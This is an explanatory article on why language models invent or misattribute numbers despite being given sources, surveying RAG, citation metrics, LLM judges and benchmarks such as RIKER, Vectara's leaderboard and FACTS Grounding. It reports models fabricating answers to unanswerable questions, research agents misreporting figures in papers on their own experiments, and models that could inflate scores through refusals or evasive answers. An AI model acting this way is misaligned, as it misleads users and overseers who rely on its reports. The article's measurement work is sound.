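# Why AI models invent numbers even when given sources

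## What it means for a number to be supported by a source

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue a piece of writing a little at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A model's training data ends at some date and covers private or obscure matters poorly, so users often supply documents with a question and ask for an answer based on them. This is called grounding. Financial analysts ground models in annual reports, and doctors ground them in clinical guidelines.

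Grounding helps, but grounded answers still contain numbers that the documents neither state nor imply, such as a saving that no report mentions or a growth rate from a different year. A wrong number looks just like a right one, so readers need a clear test for checking numbers against the documents. By the usual test, a number is supported only if the sources state it, or it follows from them by valid calculation, for the thing the sentence describes.

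### How a grounded answer comes about

Grounding a model in one short document means pasting the text in front of the question. With a whole library, a search step has to select what to paste, and this combination of search and generation is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. One encoder turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and another did the same for the question. The system retrieved the few passages whose vectors best matched the question's, joined them to the question, and passed both to the model that wrote the answer. Human evaluators compared 452 pairs of quiz questions, with one question in each pair written by the system and the other by an ungrounded model. They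 rated the system's question more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the ungrounded model's in 7.1%.

In this plain form of RAG, the system searches once, before the model starts writing, so the model cannot look up a missing figure partway through a sentence. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) surveys newer "agentic" systems, in which the model can search again as it works. The model generates text the same way in both kinds of system.

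That writing proceeds by tokens, which are words or pieces of words (a long number may take several). At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question *x*, the retrieved text *z* and the tokens *y* already written:

p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

The software builds the answer one token at a time, choosing either the most likely token or a random one weighted by the model's probabilities. The retrieved text only affects those probabilities, and the software does not compare the finished number with the source.

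Suppose the source reads "revenue rose 12%" and the answer so far reads "Revenue rose by". As an illustration, the model might give "12" a probability of 4% without the source and 95% with it, leaving 5% for other tokens. If the software picks tokens at random according to these probabilities and an answer needs twenty such figures, all twenty will be right only about 36% of the time (0.95 to the twentieth power). Always picking the most likely token removes this risk, but it doesn't help when that token is wrong.

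*Trusting Your Evidence* (2023) uses the same comparison as a remedy. Its method runs the model with and without the source, divides each token's probability with the source by its probability without it, and multiplies the token's ordinary probability by that ratio raised to a power α. At α = 0 the probabilities don't change, and larger values favour tokens that the source made more likely. This makes the source's figures more likely to appear, but the model can still produce others.

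Models have components that help them copy from a text. *DySCO* (2026) describes "retrieval heads", fewer than 5% of a model's attention heads (the components that carry information from one position in the text to another), which attend to an earlier occurrence of the token that comes next. Recall from training competes with copying. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) gave three small models sentences containing a false answer. When the sentence presented the false answer as established fact, the models copied it and almost never gave the true one. When the sentence only mentioned the false name in passing, they tended to answer from memory. The test used names and places, so it doesn't directly measure how models handle numbers, but it shows that a source's wording affects whether a model copies from it.

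Lewis and colleagues had already found that their system could give correct answers that were missing from its sources, and they counted this as a strength. On one set of questions, it correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved passage contained the answer, where a system that could only copy would have scored zero. To force copying, *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) adds a separate pathway that can output only tokens present in the context, but a learned gate still mixes this pathway with ordinary generation.

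A model can invent a number when the source has no figure to copy. In the business prose of its training data, "Revenue rose by" is nearly always followed by a number. The probabilities of the possible next words must add up to one whether or not the source gives a figure. If the source reads only "revenue rose", the probability that would have gone to "12" spreads over figures that sound right for a company of that sort, and the model outputs one of them. The model could have ended the sentence at "rose", or written that the report gives no percentage. But that wording has to be likely enough before the model writes "by", because the grammar then favors a number.

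Real documents often contain figures that a reader can't work out from the rest of the document. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) blanked out figures in the annual reports of nine companies and asked financial experts whether a reader could recover each one from the report's tables and the neighbouring sentences. The experts judged only 300 of the 1,124 figures recoverable. The companies' staff had the other 824 when they wrote the reports, but a model that imitates the style of an annual report, given only the tables, doesn't have them.

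### Four kinds of unsupported number

In a constructed example, the whole source is one sentence: "Revenue rose 12% to $84 million, and staff fell from 410 to 389." A model answers: "Revenue grew 12%, from $75 million the year before. The company cut its staff by 5.1%, saving $3.2 million, and made a profit of $84 million."

| Number in the answer | Basis in the source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 12% growth | stated | supported |
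| $75 million prior revenue | 84 ÷ 1.12 = 75 | supported, derived |
| 5.1% staff cut | 21 ÷ 410 ≈ 5.1% | supported, derived |
| $3.2 million savings | none | unsupported, invented |
| $84 million profit | the figure for revenue | unsupported, attached to the wrong thing |

Three of the five numbers are supported, or 60%. (The $75 million is only as exact as its ingredients. If the source rounded both the 12% and the $84 million to whole numbers, the earlier revenue lay somewhere between $74.2 million and $75.8 million, so an answer of "$75.00 million" would claim too much.)

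An *invented* number has no counterpart in the source. The $84 million profit is a real figure *attached to the wrong thing*. The example doesn't include two other kinds of error. If the answer had put revenue at $48 million, it would have *altered* a stated figure. If it had put the staff cut at 5.4%, it would have *miscalculated* by dividing the 21 lost jobs by the new headcount of 389 instead of the old one of 410. *Benford's Curse* (2025) notes that "numerical hallucination" has no universally accepted definition and that the term covers miscounting as well as fabrication. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (Li and Liu, 2026) also grades unsupported figures by how easily a checker can detect them.

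In at least one setting, most unsupported numbers were real values attached to the wrong thing. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numerical claims in papers that AI research agents had written about their own experiments. Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 appeared in the agents' files but belonged to something else. One paper credited its proposed method with a score of 0.9992 that came from the baseline run. Another reported an overhead multiplier of 1.57, but the files contain that value only as a timing in seconds. After the researchers corrected for how they had drawn the sample, the misattributed share was 81%. The share may well be lower for an answer drawn from a single page of prose, because agents' working directories hold thousands of similar numbers.

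*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports 59 expert-confirmed errors in answers about heart treatment, and 25 of those errors were altered numeric thresholds. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) describes a miscalculation in which a model wrongly added two figures from its source and arrived at $50 million.

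Even careful human readers miss some of these errors. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a source in which an illness affected 100 people, 95 passengers and 5 crew. The model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew", and the original annotators missed the error. A re-examination of the same dataset turned up 3,540 more errors of all kinds, about a quarter of them inconsistencies of number or logic.

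All these verdicts concern *faithfulness*, which is whether an answer agrees with the sources provided. *Factuality* is whether it agrees with the world, and an answer can have either property without the other. Suppose the company really did save $3.2 million, and the model's training data included a news story about it. The figure is factual but unsupported, because the source does not contain it. Or suppose the source misprints revenue as $84 million when it was really $81 million. An answer that repeats $84 million is faithful to the source but not factual.

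The choice of standard can change whether human or model summaries score higher. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) checked claims of every kind, including numbers, against outside knowledge, and human-written summaries scored higher than model-written ones. In earlier work that checked claims only against the source document, the models did better. The paper attributes the difference to human writers more often adding true background on purpose, which a source-only check counts as an error. When someone asks for an answer based only on the documents provided, faithfulness is the right standard, because they can't use those documents to check an outside figure, even a true one.

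### Citation precision and citation recall

Many grounded systems attach citations to their sentences, which gives a checker something definite to test. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined the two standard measures and had people apply them by hand:

citation recall = statements that their citations fully support ÷ statements that need a citation

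citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

A month later Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, released ALCE, the first reproducible benchmark to compute both measures automatically. ALCE uses a smaller model trained for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one text follows from another. The model scores a sentence 1 if all the passages it cites jointly support it and 0 if they do not. Recall is the average of these scores. A citation scores 1 for precision only if its sentence scored 1 and the citation is not "irrelevant", which means that it cannot support the sentence alone and the remaining citations can do so without it.

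The same company will serve for an example. Source A is the sentence about revenue and staff, and source B is a news item reporting that the Leeds office closed in March. The answer has four sentences:

- "Revenue was about $75 million the year before." It cites A, which supports it.
- "Staff fell by 21, and the Leeds office closed in March." It cites A and B. Neither is enough alone, but together they support the sentence, so both citations count.
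- "The closure saved $3.2 million." It cites B, which contains no such figure.
- "Profit was $84 million." It cites nothing.

Two of the four sentences are fully supported, so citation recall is 50%. Three of the four citations help support their sentences, so citation precision is 75%. The uncited profit figure lowers recall but doesn't affect precision, so a system can raise its precision by citing less.

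Neither measure counts individual numbers. A sentence with four correct figures and one invented figure fails, just as a sentence that is entirely wrong does. Liu and colleagues found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences from four search engines in early 2023, but that result covers claims of every kind, so it can't be used as a rate of unsupported numbers.

### Digit matching and LLM judges

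The easiest way to check the numbers themselves is to extract each one from the answer and search the source for the same digits. In the first constructed answer, this check correctly accepts the 12% and rejects the invented $3.2 million. It gets the other three wrong, rejecting the valid $75 million and 5.1% and accepting the $84 million "profit" because "84" appears in the source.

Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, attribute the false rejections to good summaries rounding numbers, converting units and deriving new figures. For example, a summary can fairly give 2,487,000 as "approximately 2.5 million", or add two quarters of $1.2 billion and $1.3 billion to get $2.5 billion for the half-year. Of the 300 recoverable figures that Zhang and colleagues studied, 88 required a calculation. A matcher can allow for rounding, and Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*,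 sets out explicit rules for how much. But looser matching does not reduce false acceptances. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested whether a reported value appeared anywhere in the agents' files, the check accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers.

Most studies use an LLM judge, a language model that receives the source, the answer and a set of instructions, and returns a label. *CryptoAnalystBench* (2026), for instance, instructs its judge to be lenient about rounding and to check whether a value can be derived before flagging it. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of benchmarks from Google DeepMind, counts a whole response as inaccurate if it contains a single ungrounded claim. It averages the scores of two judges from different companies, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, because models tend to favour their own output.

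A judge model can work out that 84 ÷ 1.12 is 75, but it also makes mistakes. The FACTS researchers compared their judges with human ratings of 320 responses, of which 68 were ungrounded. Their published accuracy figures imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 of the 68, and that GPT-5 caught 46 but wrongly flagged 69 grounded responses. That test used judges from 2025 and covered all claims. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, on numbers alone. They found that it recognised 95% of the supported figures but accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones. All 19 were real values attached to the wrong thing.

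Errors in the other direction, where the judge wrongly flags claims, can be just as large. In the cardiology study, an automated verifier raised 606 flags, and 235 of them were wrong. A published rate of unsupported claims can therefore be too high or too low, depending on the judge, unless people have checked a sample of the judge's verdicts.

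## Questions the documents do not answer: a study of 35 models

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run). A program filled a database with made-up facts, generated documents from it, and then generated questions whose answers it could look up there, so Roig didn't need a judge model to score the models' answers. Some questions asked for things the documents didn't contain, so the only right response was to abstain. Given a small set of documents, the best model made up an answer to about 1% of these unanswerable questions, but the median model did so for about a quarter.

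### An answer key that comes before the documents

*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) describes the method in full and names it RIKER, short for Retrieval Intelligence and Knowledge Extraction Rating. The database holds names, dates, amounts and relationships, and a record of which clauses each document leaves out. Templates turn these records into commercial leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations, varying the tone, the order of the sections and the standard wording. No language model writes the text. All three document types draw on the same pools of names, so the agent who closed a lease can also appear in a field report and a staff evaluation, much as in a real company's files. A new random seed produces a new set of documents that are not in any model's training data.

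The questions come in twelve levels, which fall into these groups:

| Group | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| One document | the monthly rent in a given lease | the figure in the lease |
| Several documents | the total monthly rent across all leases | a sum from the database |
| Probe: absent entity | the rent on a lease between two parties who appear nowhere | "Unknown" |
| Probe: absent field | the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause | "N/A" |

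The names in the absent-entity probes come from unused parts of the same pools, so they look just like the names that appear in the documents. Each question specifies an answer format, and a program compares the answer with the key. The *fabrication rate* is the share of probes that a model gets wrong. Roig calls accuracy on the one-document questions "grounding", but that word usually means supplying the documents, so "facts found" is clearer.

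These rates cover names as well as numbers, because each probe is a question about either a name or an amount. Neither of Roig's papers reports how many probes there are of each kind, though the published examples are about sums of money. A fabricated amount can also be a real figure attached to the wrong thing. For example, a model asked for a missing pet deposit might copy the deposit from another lease. The scoring counts this the same as an invented number.

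Nearly all of the study's 172 billion tokens came from feeding in the same documents repeatedly. The study sent each question to the model with the whole document set, eight times at each of four temperatures (settings that control how random the output is). The sets filled 32,000, 128,000 or 200,000 tokens of context (32K, 128K and 200K). In the 2025 version of the benchmark, the smallest set held 110 short documents and the largest held 637.

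The number of different probes was much smaller. Most of the published rates at 32K are exact fractions of 1,008, which fits 126 probes asked eight times each. The lowest rate, 1.19%, would then be 12 wrong answers. This was still many more probes than in the 2025 study, which had about 11 at that length. In that study, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B fabricated answers to 41% of the probes, a high rate that Roig attributed to the small number of questions. In the larger study, its rate was 7%.

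### Fabrication rates and the length of the context

The table below uses each model's lowest fabrication rate across the temperatures and hardware tested. This makes the models look slightly better than they would in practice, because a user can't know the best setting beforehand. The medians are calculated from Roig's figures for the individual models.

| Context | Models | Lowest rate | Median rate | Models below 10% |
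|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32K | 35 | 1.19% (GLM 4.5) | 25.8% | 7 |
| 128K | 26 | 3.19% (GLM 4.5) | 30.1% | 5 |
| 200K | 11 | 10.25% (Qwen3-Next-80B) | 41.0% | 0 |

Of the seven models below 10% at 32K, five had rates between 5% and just over 7%. Larger models did not consistently fabricate less. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 fabricated on 40% of probes, the 70-billion version on 50% and the 405-billion version on 27%. Roig concludes that a model's family predicts its fabrication rate better than its size does. That seems broadly right, although GLM 4.7 had a rate of 16% at 32K while the other three GLM models stayed between 1% and 7%.

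The 25% rate covers only questions with no answer in the documents, not all questions. If 5 in every 100 questions have no answer there, the median model fabricates an answer to a little over one question in 100. Someone who asks a model to fill in a long form from a file that lacks many of the answers will get a much larger share of fabricated ones.

The rows of the table also cover different models, which complicates the comparison between them. A model sat the longer tests only if it natively supported the length, and that rule removed five of the seven leaders before 200K, GLM 4.5 among them. For the eleven models that took all three tests, the median rate was 23% at 32K, 22% at 128K and 41% at 200K. So for this group nearly all the damage came after 128K. (Web research agents have a comparable weakness, as their citations become less accurate when their searches multiply.)

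GLM 4.6, one of the two leaders that did reach 200K, officially supports that length, but its fabrication rate rose from 7% at 32K to 14% at 128K and 70% at 200K. At 200K it also found only 58% of the facts that were present, down from 95% at 32K. Some models get stuck repeating themselves in long contexts until they hit the output limit, but that happened in fewer than 5% of GLM 4.6's answers, so it can't explain the change. The smaller 2025 study found the same pattern, with rates of 10%, 23% and 79%.

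Neither paper explains why. The cause may be the model or the software that ran it. DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated on 14% of the probes at 32K on one group of servers, but on only 6% to 8% on another. Roig suspects that the servers had different versions of the same software. Otherwise, the choice of hardware made little difference.

### Finding facts and declining to invent them

Llama 3.1 70B found 90% of the facts in the documents, but it fabricated answers to 53% of the questions the documents did not answer. GLM 4.5 Air found 91% of the facts and fabricated answers to 6% of the unanswerable questions. The two models would have scored about the same on a test made up only of answerable questions.

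A likely reason is that skill at copying doesn't help when there is nothing to copy. A question about a pet deposit that the documents don't mention still calls for an amount, and the context is full of other amounts in the right format. Roig suggests that the models with low rates of invented answers were specifically trained to decline to answer, but didn't test the idea. Such training would have to be deliberate, because much ordinary training discourages models from declining.

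Across the 35 models at 32K, the correlation between facts found and fabrication rate is about −0.7, so models that found more facts generally invented less. Roig calls finding facts and avoiding fabrication "weakly correlated", which understates the link. But a high score for finding facts is a poor guide to how often a particular model fabricates. The 21 models that found at least 88% of the facts had fabrication rates from 2% to 53%.

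To measure the mismatch, Roig adds the two percentages and subtracts 100. At each model's best settings, this gives about +40 for Llama 3.1 70B and −5 for GLM 4.5 Air. The formula implies that a model which finds 90% of the facts should fabricate on 10% of the probes, but there's no reason to expect that. Reporting both scores is simpler. Neither means much alone, since a program that replied "Unknown" to everything would never fabricate but would also find no facts.

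### Newer models, with and without reasoning

Roig did not test closed models such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. In *Benchmarking Information Retrieval and LLM Hallucination with RIKER*, Lewis (2026) reports results from a later run of the same benchmark on 91 models and variants, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 but no Claude or Gemini.

The newer models did much better. None of the late-2025 open-weight models in Roig's study had kept fabrication below 10% at 200K, but about half a year later, 18 of 54 entries did. At that length, GPT-5.4 fabricated on 0.7% of the probes and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on 0.3%. Neither did worse at 200K than at 32K, so a longer context doesn't always increase fabrication.

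Both of those scores came with reasoning switched on, a mode in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Lewis ran several models both ways. These are the results for three of them at 32K:

| Model | Facts found, reasoning off | Facts found, reasoning on | Fabrication, reasoning off | Fabrication, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.4% | 97.1% | 15.9% | 1.6% |
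| Nvidia Nemotron 3 Super | 92.5% | 94.6% | 69.9% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.1% | 99.7% | 14.4% | 28.4% |

Turning on reasoning barely changed how many facts these models found, but it greatly changed how often they fabricated answers. It removed most of the fabrication for GPT-5.4 and Nemotron but doubled the rate for Qwen3.6-27B, which Lewis does not explain. With reasoning on, Qwen3.6-27B had the best one-document score of all 91 entries, yet it made up answers to more than a quarter of the questions the documents did not answer. Newer models, like older ones, can therefore be good at finding facts but poor at declining to answer when the facts are missing.

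All of this evidence comes from two companies that work together. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI systems to businesses. Lewis works for Signal65, an analysis firm that ran the newer tests in partnership with Kamiwaza and had lent the servers for Roig's studies. Neither company rates a Kamiwaza product in these papers, but both gain if their benchmark becomes widely used. Roig notes that nobody has yet replicated the findings with a different method.

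Roig also discloses that generative AI drafted most of the 2026 paper and built its tables, which human researchers then reviewed. At least one error seems to remain, since two tables described as using the same settings give GLM 4.5's fabrication rate at 32K as 1.88% and 1.29%. The difference is too small to affect any of the conclusions, but it is a reason not to rely on the decimals.

### Temperature as a remedy

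Developers who want reliable answers often set the temperature to zero. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. At *T* = 1 the probabilities don't change. As *T* approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one, so at zero the software picks that token every time.

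Lowering the temperature to zero should reduce fabrication if the model's most likely answer is to abstain, and increase it if the most likely answer is an invented number. Suppose that, for a question the documents do not answer, a model gives "N/A" a probability of 60% and "$500" a probability of 40%. It always abstains at *T* = 0 and fabricates in 40% of runs at *T* = 1. If the probabilities are swapped, it always fabricates at *T* = 0 but abstains in 40% of runs at *T* = 1.

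Roig compared temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 in 90 combinations of model, context length and hardware. A temperature of zero gave the lowest fabrication rate in 42 combinations (47%), and a higher setting did in the other 48. Roig interprets this as evidence that setting the temperature to zero can increase fabrication for most models.

Temperature zero came out best 47% of the time, which is, if anything, slightly in its favour. It was compared with three other settings, so it would have come out best only about a quarter of the time if temperature had no effect. The effects were mostly small. Choosing the best temperature and hardware for Llama 3.1 70B lowered its fabrication rate from 53% to just under 50%, a far smaller difference than the one between that model and GLM 4.5 Air.

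The one clear drawback of setting the temperature to zero was endless repetition, which occurred in 14% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers at a context length of 128K tokens, compared with 2% at *T* = 1. Once a repeated phrase becomes the most likely continuation, software that always picks the most likely token keeps repeating it. A user with long documents may have good reason to raise the temperature a little to avoid this repetition, but not to prevent invented answers.

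### Passages that fall short of an answer

RIKER gives the model every document and asks about things that are either plainly stated or missing. Its documents have none of the scanning errors, contradictions and odd formats of real files, and Roig concedes that a good score on them doesn't guarantee a good score on real ones. RIKER also leaves out the search step of retrieval-augmented generation, which usually returns passages on the right subject that may still lack the fact the user asked for.

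*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study done largely at Google, defines a context as sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in the context. Applying this test doesn't require knowing the true answer, and a context that contains an error can still be sufficient. For the question "By what percentage did revenue rise?", a report that says only "revenue rose" is insufficient. A report that gives the revenue for both years is sufficient, because the reader can calculate the percentage. A report that gives two different percentages and no way to choose between them is insufficient.

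To sort questions in bulk, the researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Pro this definition and one worked example. The model's labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. The researchers then used the model to sort three standard question sets, again without separating numbers from other answers. In one set, where each answer requires combining facts from several passages, more than half the questions came with insufficient context.

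Retrieved passages made the models of the time less willing to abstain:

| Model | Abstained without passages | Abstained with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

Part of that fall was appropriate, since the passages did answer many of the questions. But when the context was insufficient, the models tended to give a wrong answer more often than they abstained. Joren and colleagues think that the mere presence of material on the subject may have raised the models' confidence. These models all date from 2024, and Lewis's results for GPT-5.4 suggest that the behaviour is no longer universal. However, RIKER's questions ask about things that are clearly absent from the documents, which is probably easier to spot than a passage that almost answers the question.

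The same models also correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context. Some of these answers came from memory, and others were lucky guesses, which are much more likely on a yes-or-no question than on one that asks for a dollar amount. The study counts them all as successes because it measures whether an answer is true, not whether the documents support it.

The researchers tried two remedies. First, they retrained smaller models on examples in which "I don't know" replaced the original answer. The retrained models often gave more correct answers, but they still made things up more often than they abstained. In some versions, a model called Mistral 3 did abstain more but gave fewer correct answers.

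The second remedy added a filter without changing the model. A simple statistical model predicted whether an answer was wrong, using the original model's estimate that its answer was right and a smaller model's classification of whether the context was sufficient. The system withheld any answer whose predicted risk of error was too high. Among the answers that remained, the share of correct ones rose by up to 2% to 10%, depending on the model. But for Google's Gemma 27B on the questions that combine several passages, the sufficiency classification added nothing to the model's own estimate.

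Joren and colleagues considered withholding every answer when the context is insufficient, but rejected this stricter rule because it would discard all the correct answers from memory. Users who have asked for figures from the documents alone have no use for those answers, so the stricter rule is better for them. It would still depend on a rater whose best version misjudged 7% of the test cases.

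## Summaries of a single document: the Vectara and FACTS Grounding benchmarks

When a model summarises one document, there is no search step to go wrong, and everything the user asks for is in the text. Models still add content that the document doesn't support. Two public leaderboards track how often this happens. Vectara, a company that sells tools for grounded AI, runs one, and Google DeepMind runs the other, FACTS Grounding. Both use models to find unsupported claims of every kind, not just numbers.

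### Vectara's first leaderboard

Vectara launched its leaderboard in 2023. The company gave each model about 1,000 articles, one at a time, with instructions to write a concise summary using only the text provided. The articles came from sources such as BBC News, CNN and Wikipedia. Their median length was 217 words, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025), a paper written largely by Vectara staff.

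A small model called HHEM (the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model) then scored each summary against its article on a scale from 0 to 1. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, an early version started from a Microsoft language model that developers had trained on natural language inference and then on summaries. A score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, the usual term for unsupported content. The leaderboard reports the share of summaries that score below 0.5.

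By August 2025, the leading models on Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* had hallucination rates between about 0.6% and 1.1%, a difference of about five summaries per 1,000 articles.

### What HHEM missed, and FaithJudge

Rates that low could mean that the models had nearly stopped making things up, or that HHEM was missing their errors. FaithBench, a dataset of 750 summaries annotated by people, helps to tell which. It covers 75 articles from the leaderboard, each summarised by ten models. The annotators labelled unsupported content "unwanted" if it was a plain error, "benign" if it was true but absent from the article, and "questionable" if they couldn't decide. They found unwanted content in 396 summaries and nothing wrong in 203.

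Tamber and colleagues compared the open version of HHEM with the human labels for those two groups. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty summaries that a detector flags and the share of sound ones that it passes. Random guessing would score 50%, and HHEM scored 52.6%. This result and the published F1 score, a second measure, together imply that HHEM flagged only about 8% of the faulty summaries and passed about 97% of the sound ones.

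The test was harsh on HHEM because FaithBench picked articles on which HHEM and other detectors gave conflicting results. On three other datasets, HHEM scored between 64% and 77%. But a detector that misses many errors and raises few false alarms will make the models on a leaderboard look more accurate than they are. Suppose 5% of a model's summaries contain something unsupported, and the detector catches 40% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. The leaderboard would report a rate of about 2.5%, half the true one.

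Vectara's researchers built FaithJudge to catch more of these errors. It uses a full-sized language model as the judge and gives it the article, the new summary, and other models' summaries of the same article, on which people have marked each unsupported phrase, the relevant part of the source and a label. With these annotations, OpenAI's o3-mini reached a balanced accuracy of 84% on FaithBench, up from 69% at best without them. It caught 322 of the 396 faulty summaries and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 sound ones.

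FaithJudge did worse on benign additions, passing 50 of the 84 summaries with that label. A true but unsupported figure can therefore get through.

The two methods also ranked the ten models differently. Of the 45 possible pairs of models, FaithJudge put six in the opposite order from the human annotators. Vectara's HHEM leaderboard reversed 16, although its ranking was not based only on the 75 FaithBench articles.

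FaithJudge works only where people have already annotated several summaries of the same source, so Vectara can't simply apply it to thousands of new documents. Its rates also depend heavily on which model does the judging. Tamber and colleagues had three models grade the same 511 responses from each of three systems. The responses included summaries, answers to questions, and descriptions of businesses written from database records. The shares that each judge flagged were as follows:

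| Model graded | o3-mini as judge | Gemini 2.0 Flash as judge | Llama 4 Maverick as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.2% | 6.1% | 13.9% |
| o3-mini | 12.5% | 5.7% | 18.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20.5% | 14.1% | 21.5% |

Changing the judge more than tripled the rate for o3-mini, but Llama 4 Maverick came last under all three judges. A ranking under one judge is therefore safer to use than the rates, and rates from different leaderboards aren't comparable. The rates in this test are also higher than they would be for ordinary documents, because the researchers left out sources on which no model had made an annotated error.

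### Longer and harder documents

In late 2025 Vectara introduced a new leaderboard, partly because the top models had bunched together on the old one.

| | First set | Newer set |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | about 1,000 | 7,731 |
| Length | median of 217 words | up to 32,000 tokens |
| Material | news, Wikipedia and similar | ten fields, including law, medicine and finance |
| Lowest rate among leading models | about 0.6% (August 2025) | 3.3% (late 2025) |

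About half of the new articles are what Vectara calls high-complexity texts. One, from a processor's reference manual, explains which pins control how the device starts up. The new prompt tells the model to use only the passage, adds "Do not infer", and limits the summary to 20% of the passage's length. It also gives the model a set sentence to use if it can't summarise the text.

At launch, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%, and models from Mistral, DeepSeek and IBM were close behind. Google's newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%. These models are now a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026.

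Vectara attributes the higher rates to the new articles. Its results support this, since rates were higher for complex texts than for simple ones and tended to rise with length. But Vectara also changed the prompt. It now scores summaries with its commercial version of HHEM, while the earlier leaderboard used the open version, according to Tamber and colleagues. The published figures don't show how much each change contributed.

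Longer documents would raise the rate even if models were no more likely to get any particular statement wrong, because their summaries can be longer. Under the 20% limit, a 200-word article allows a 40-word summary, while a 10,000-word report allows one of 2,000 words. A summary fails if any of its statements is unsupported. If each statement independently has a 0.5% chance of being unsupported, 2.5% of summaries with five statements will fail, and 9.5% of those with twenty.

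### FACTS Grounding

Google DeepMind (2024) released FACTS Grounding in December 2024 with 1,719 examples. According to LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, the examples use documents of up to 32,000 tokens and require detailed responses grounded entirely in the document. Models must fully answer a user's request, whereas Vectara's benchmark requires a concise summary.

A model could score well on such a test by giving responses with very little content. For example, if the request is to explain why a company's costs rose, the response could be that the report discusses the company's costs, which is true but doesn't answer the question. According to the OECD, the judges therefore first check whether the response properly addresses the request, which rules out evasive answers, and then check whether the document supports the whole response.

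Vectara leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate and reports the share of articles that a model did summarise as a separate "answer rate". Suppose a model makes errors in 3% of its summaries of 900 easy articles and 30% of its summaries of 100 hard ones. Its hallucination rate is 5.7% if it summarises everything but falls to 3% if it refuses the hard articles, and only the answer rate of 90% shows that it refused any. The first step in FACTS is meant to count refusals as failures. Under that rule, refusing the hard articles would lower the model's score from 94.3% to 87.3%.

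The first version of FACTS Grounding combined the verdicts of three judges, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to limit bias towards particular models. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash led at first, with 83.6%, and a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro later raised the top score to 87.8%.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) made a second version of FACTS Grounding one of four tests in a larger suite. The other three cover questions about images, questions that a model must answer from memory, and questions that it must answer by searching. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average, at 68.8%. Because the average combines all four tests, a model can raise it without becoming more faithful to documents. When Google compared Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Pro, it highlighted the gains in search and memory.

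The second version also has new judges, so its scores aren't directly comparable with earlier ones. Because the judges make errors, a score of 70% doesn't mean that three in ten responses contain something made up. When *The FACTS Leaderboard* compared the judges with human raters, GPT-5, one of the two new judges, wrongly flagged 27% of the grounded responses. If it did so at that rate across the whole benchmark, a model whose responses were all grounded would score only about 73% from that judge.

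### Do reasoning models summarise less faithfully?

On Vectara's newer set, some of the most capable models had hallucination rates above 10%. Besides Gemini 3 Pro, Vectara lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1. It calls them "thinking" (reasoning) models but doesn't explain why their rates are high.

These results alone can't show that reasoning is the cause, because Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also differ in size, generation and training. A proper test would run the same model with reasoning on and off. Lewis did this with questions that the documents couldn't answer, and the effect differed sharply from model to model.

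Other summarisation results show no such penalty for reasoning models. On Vectara's first set, o3-mini at high reasoning effort had a hallucination rate of 0.8%, among the best. When Tamber and colleagues applied FaithJudge to 222 summaries from each model, it flagged 32 by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, and 31 by Gemini 2.0 Flash, a non-reasoning model. Those articles were mostly short, so these results don't rule out a penalty on long documents. However, the first version of FACTS Grounding used documents up to the same maximum length as Vectara's newer set, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.8% on it, against 84.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

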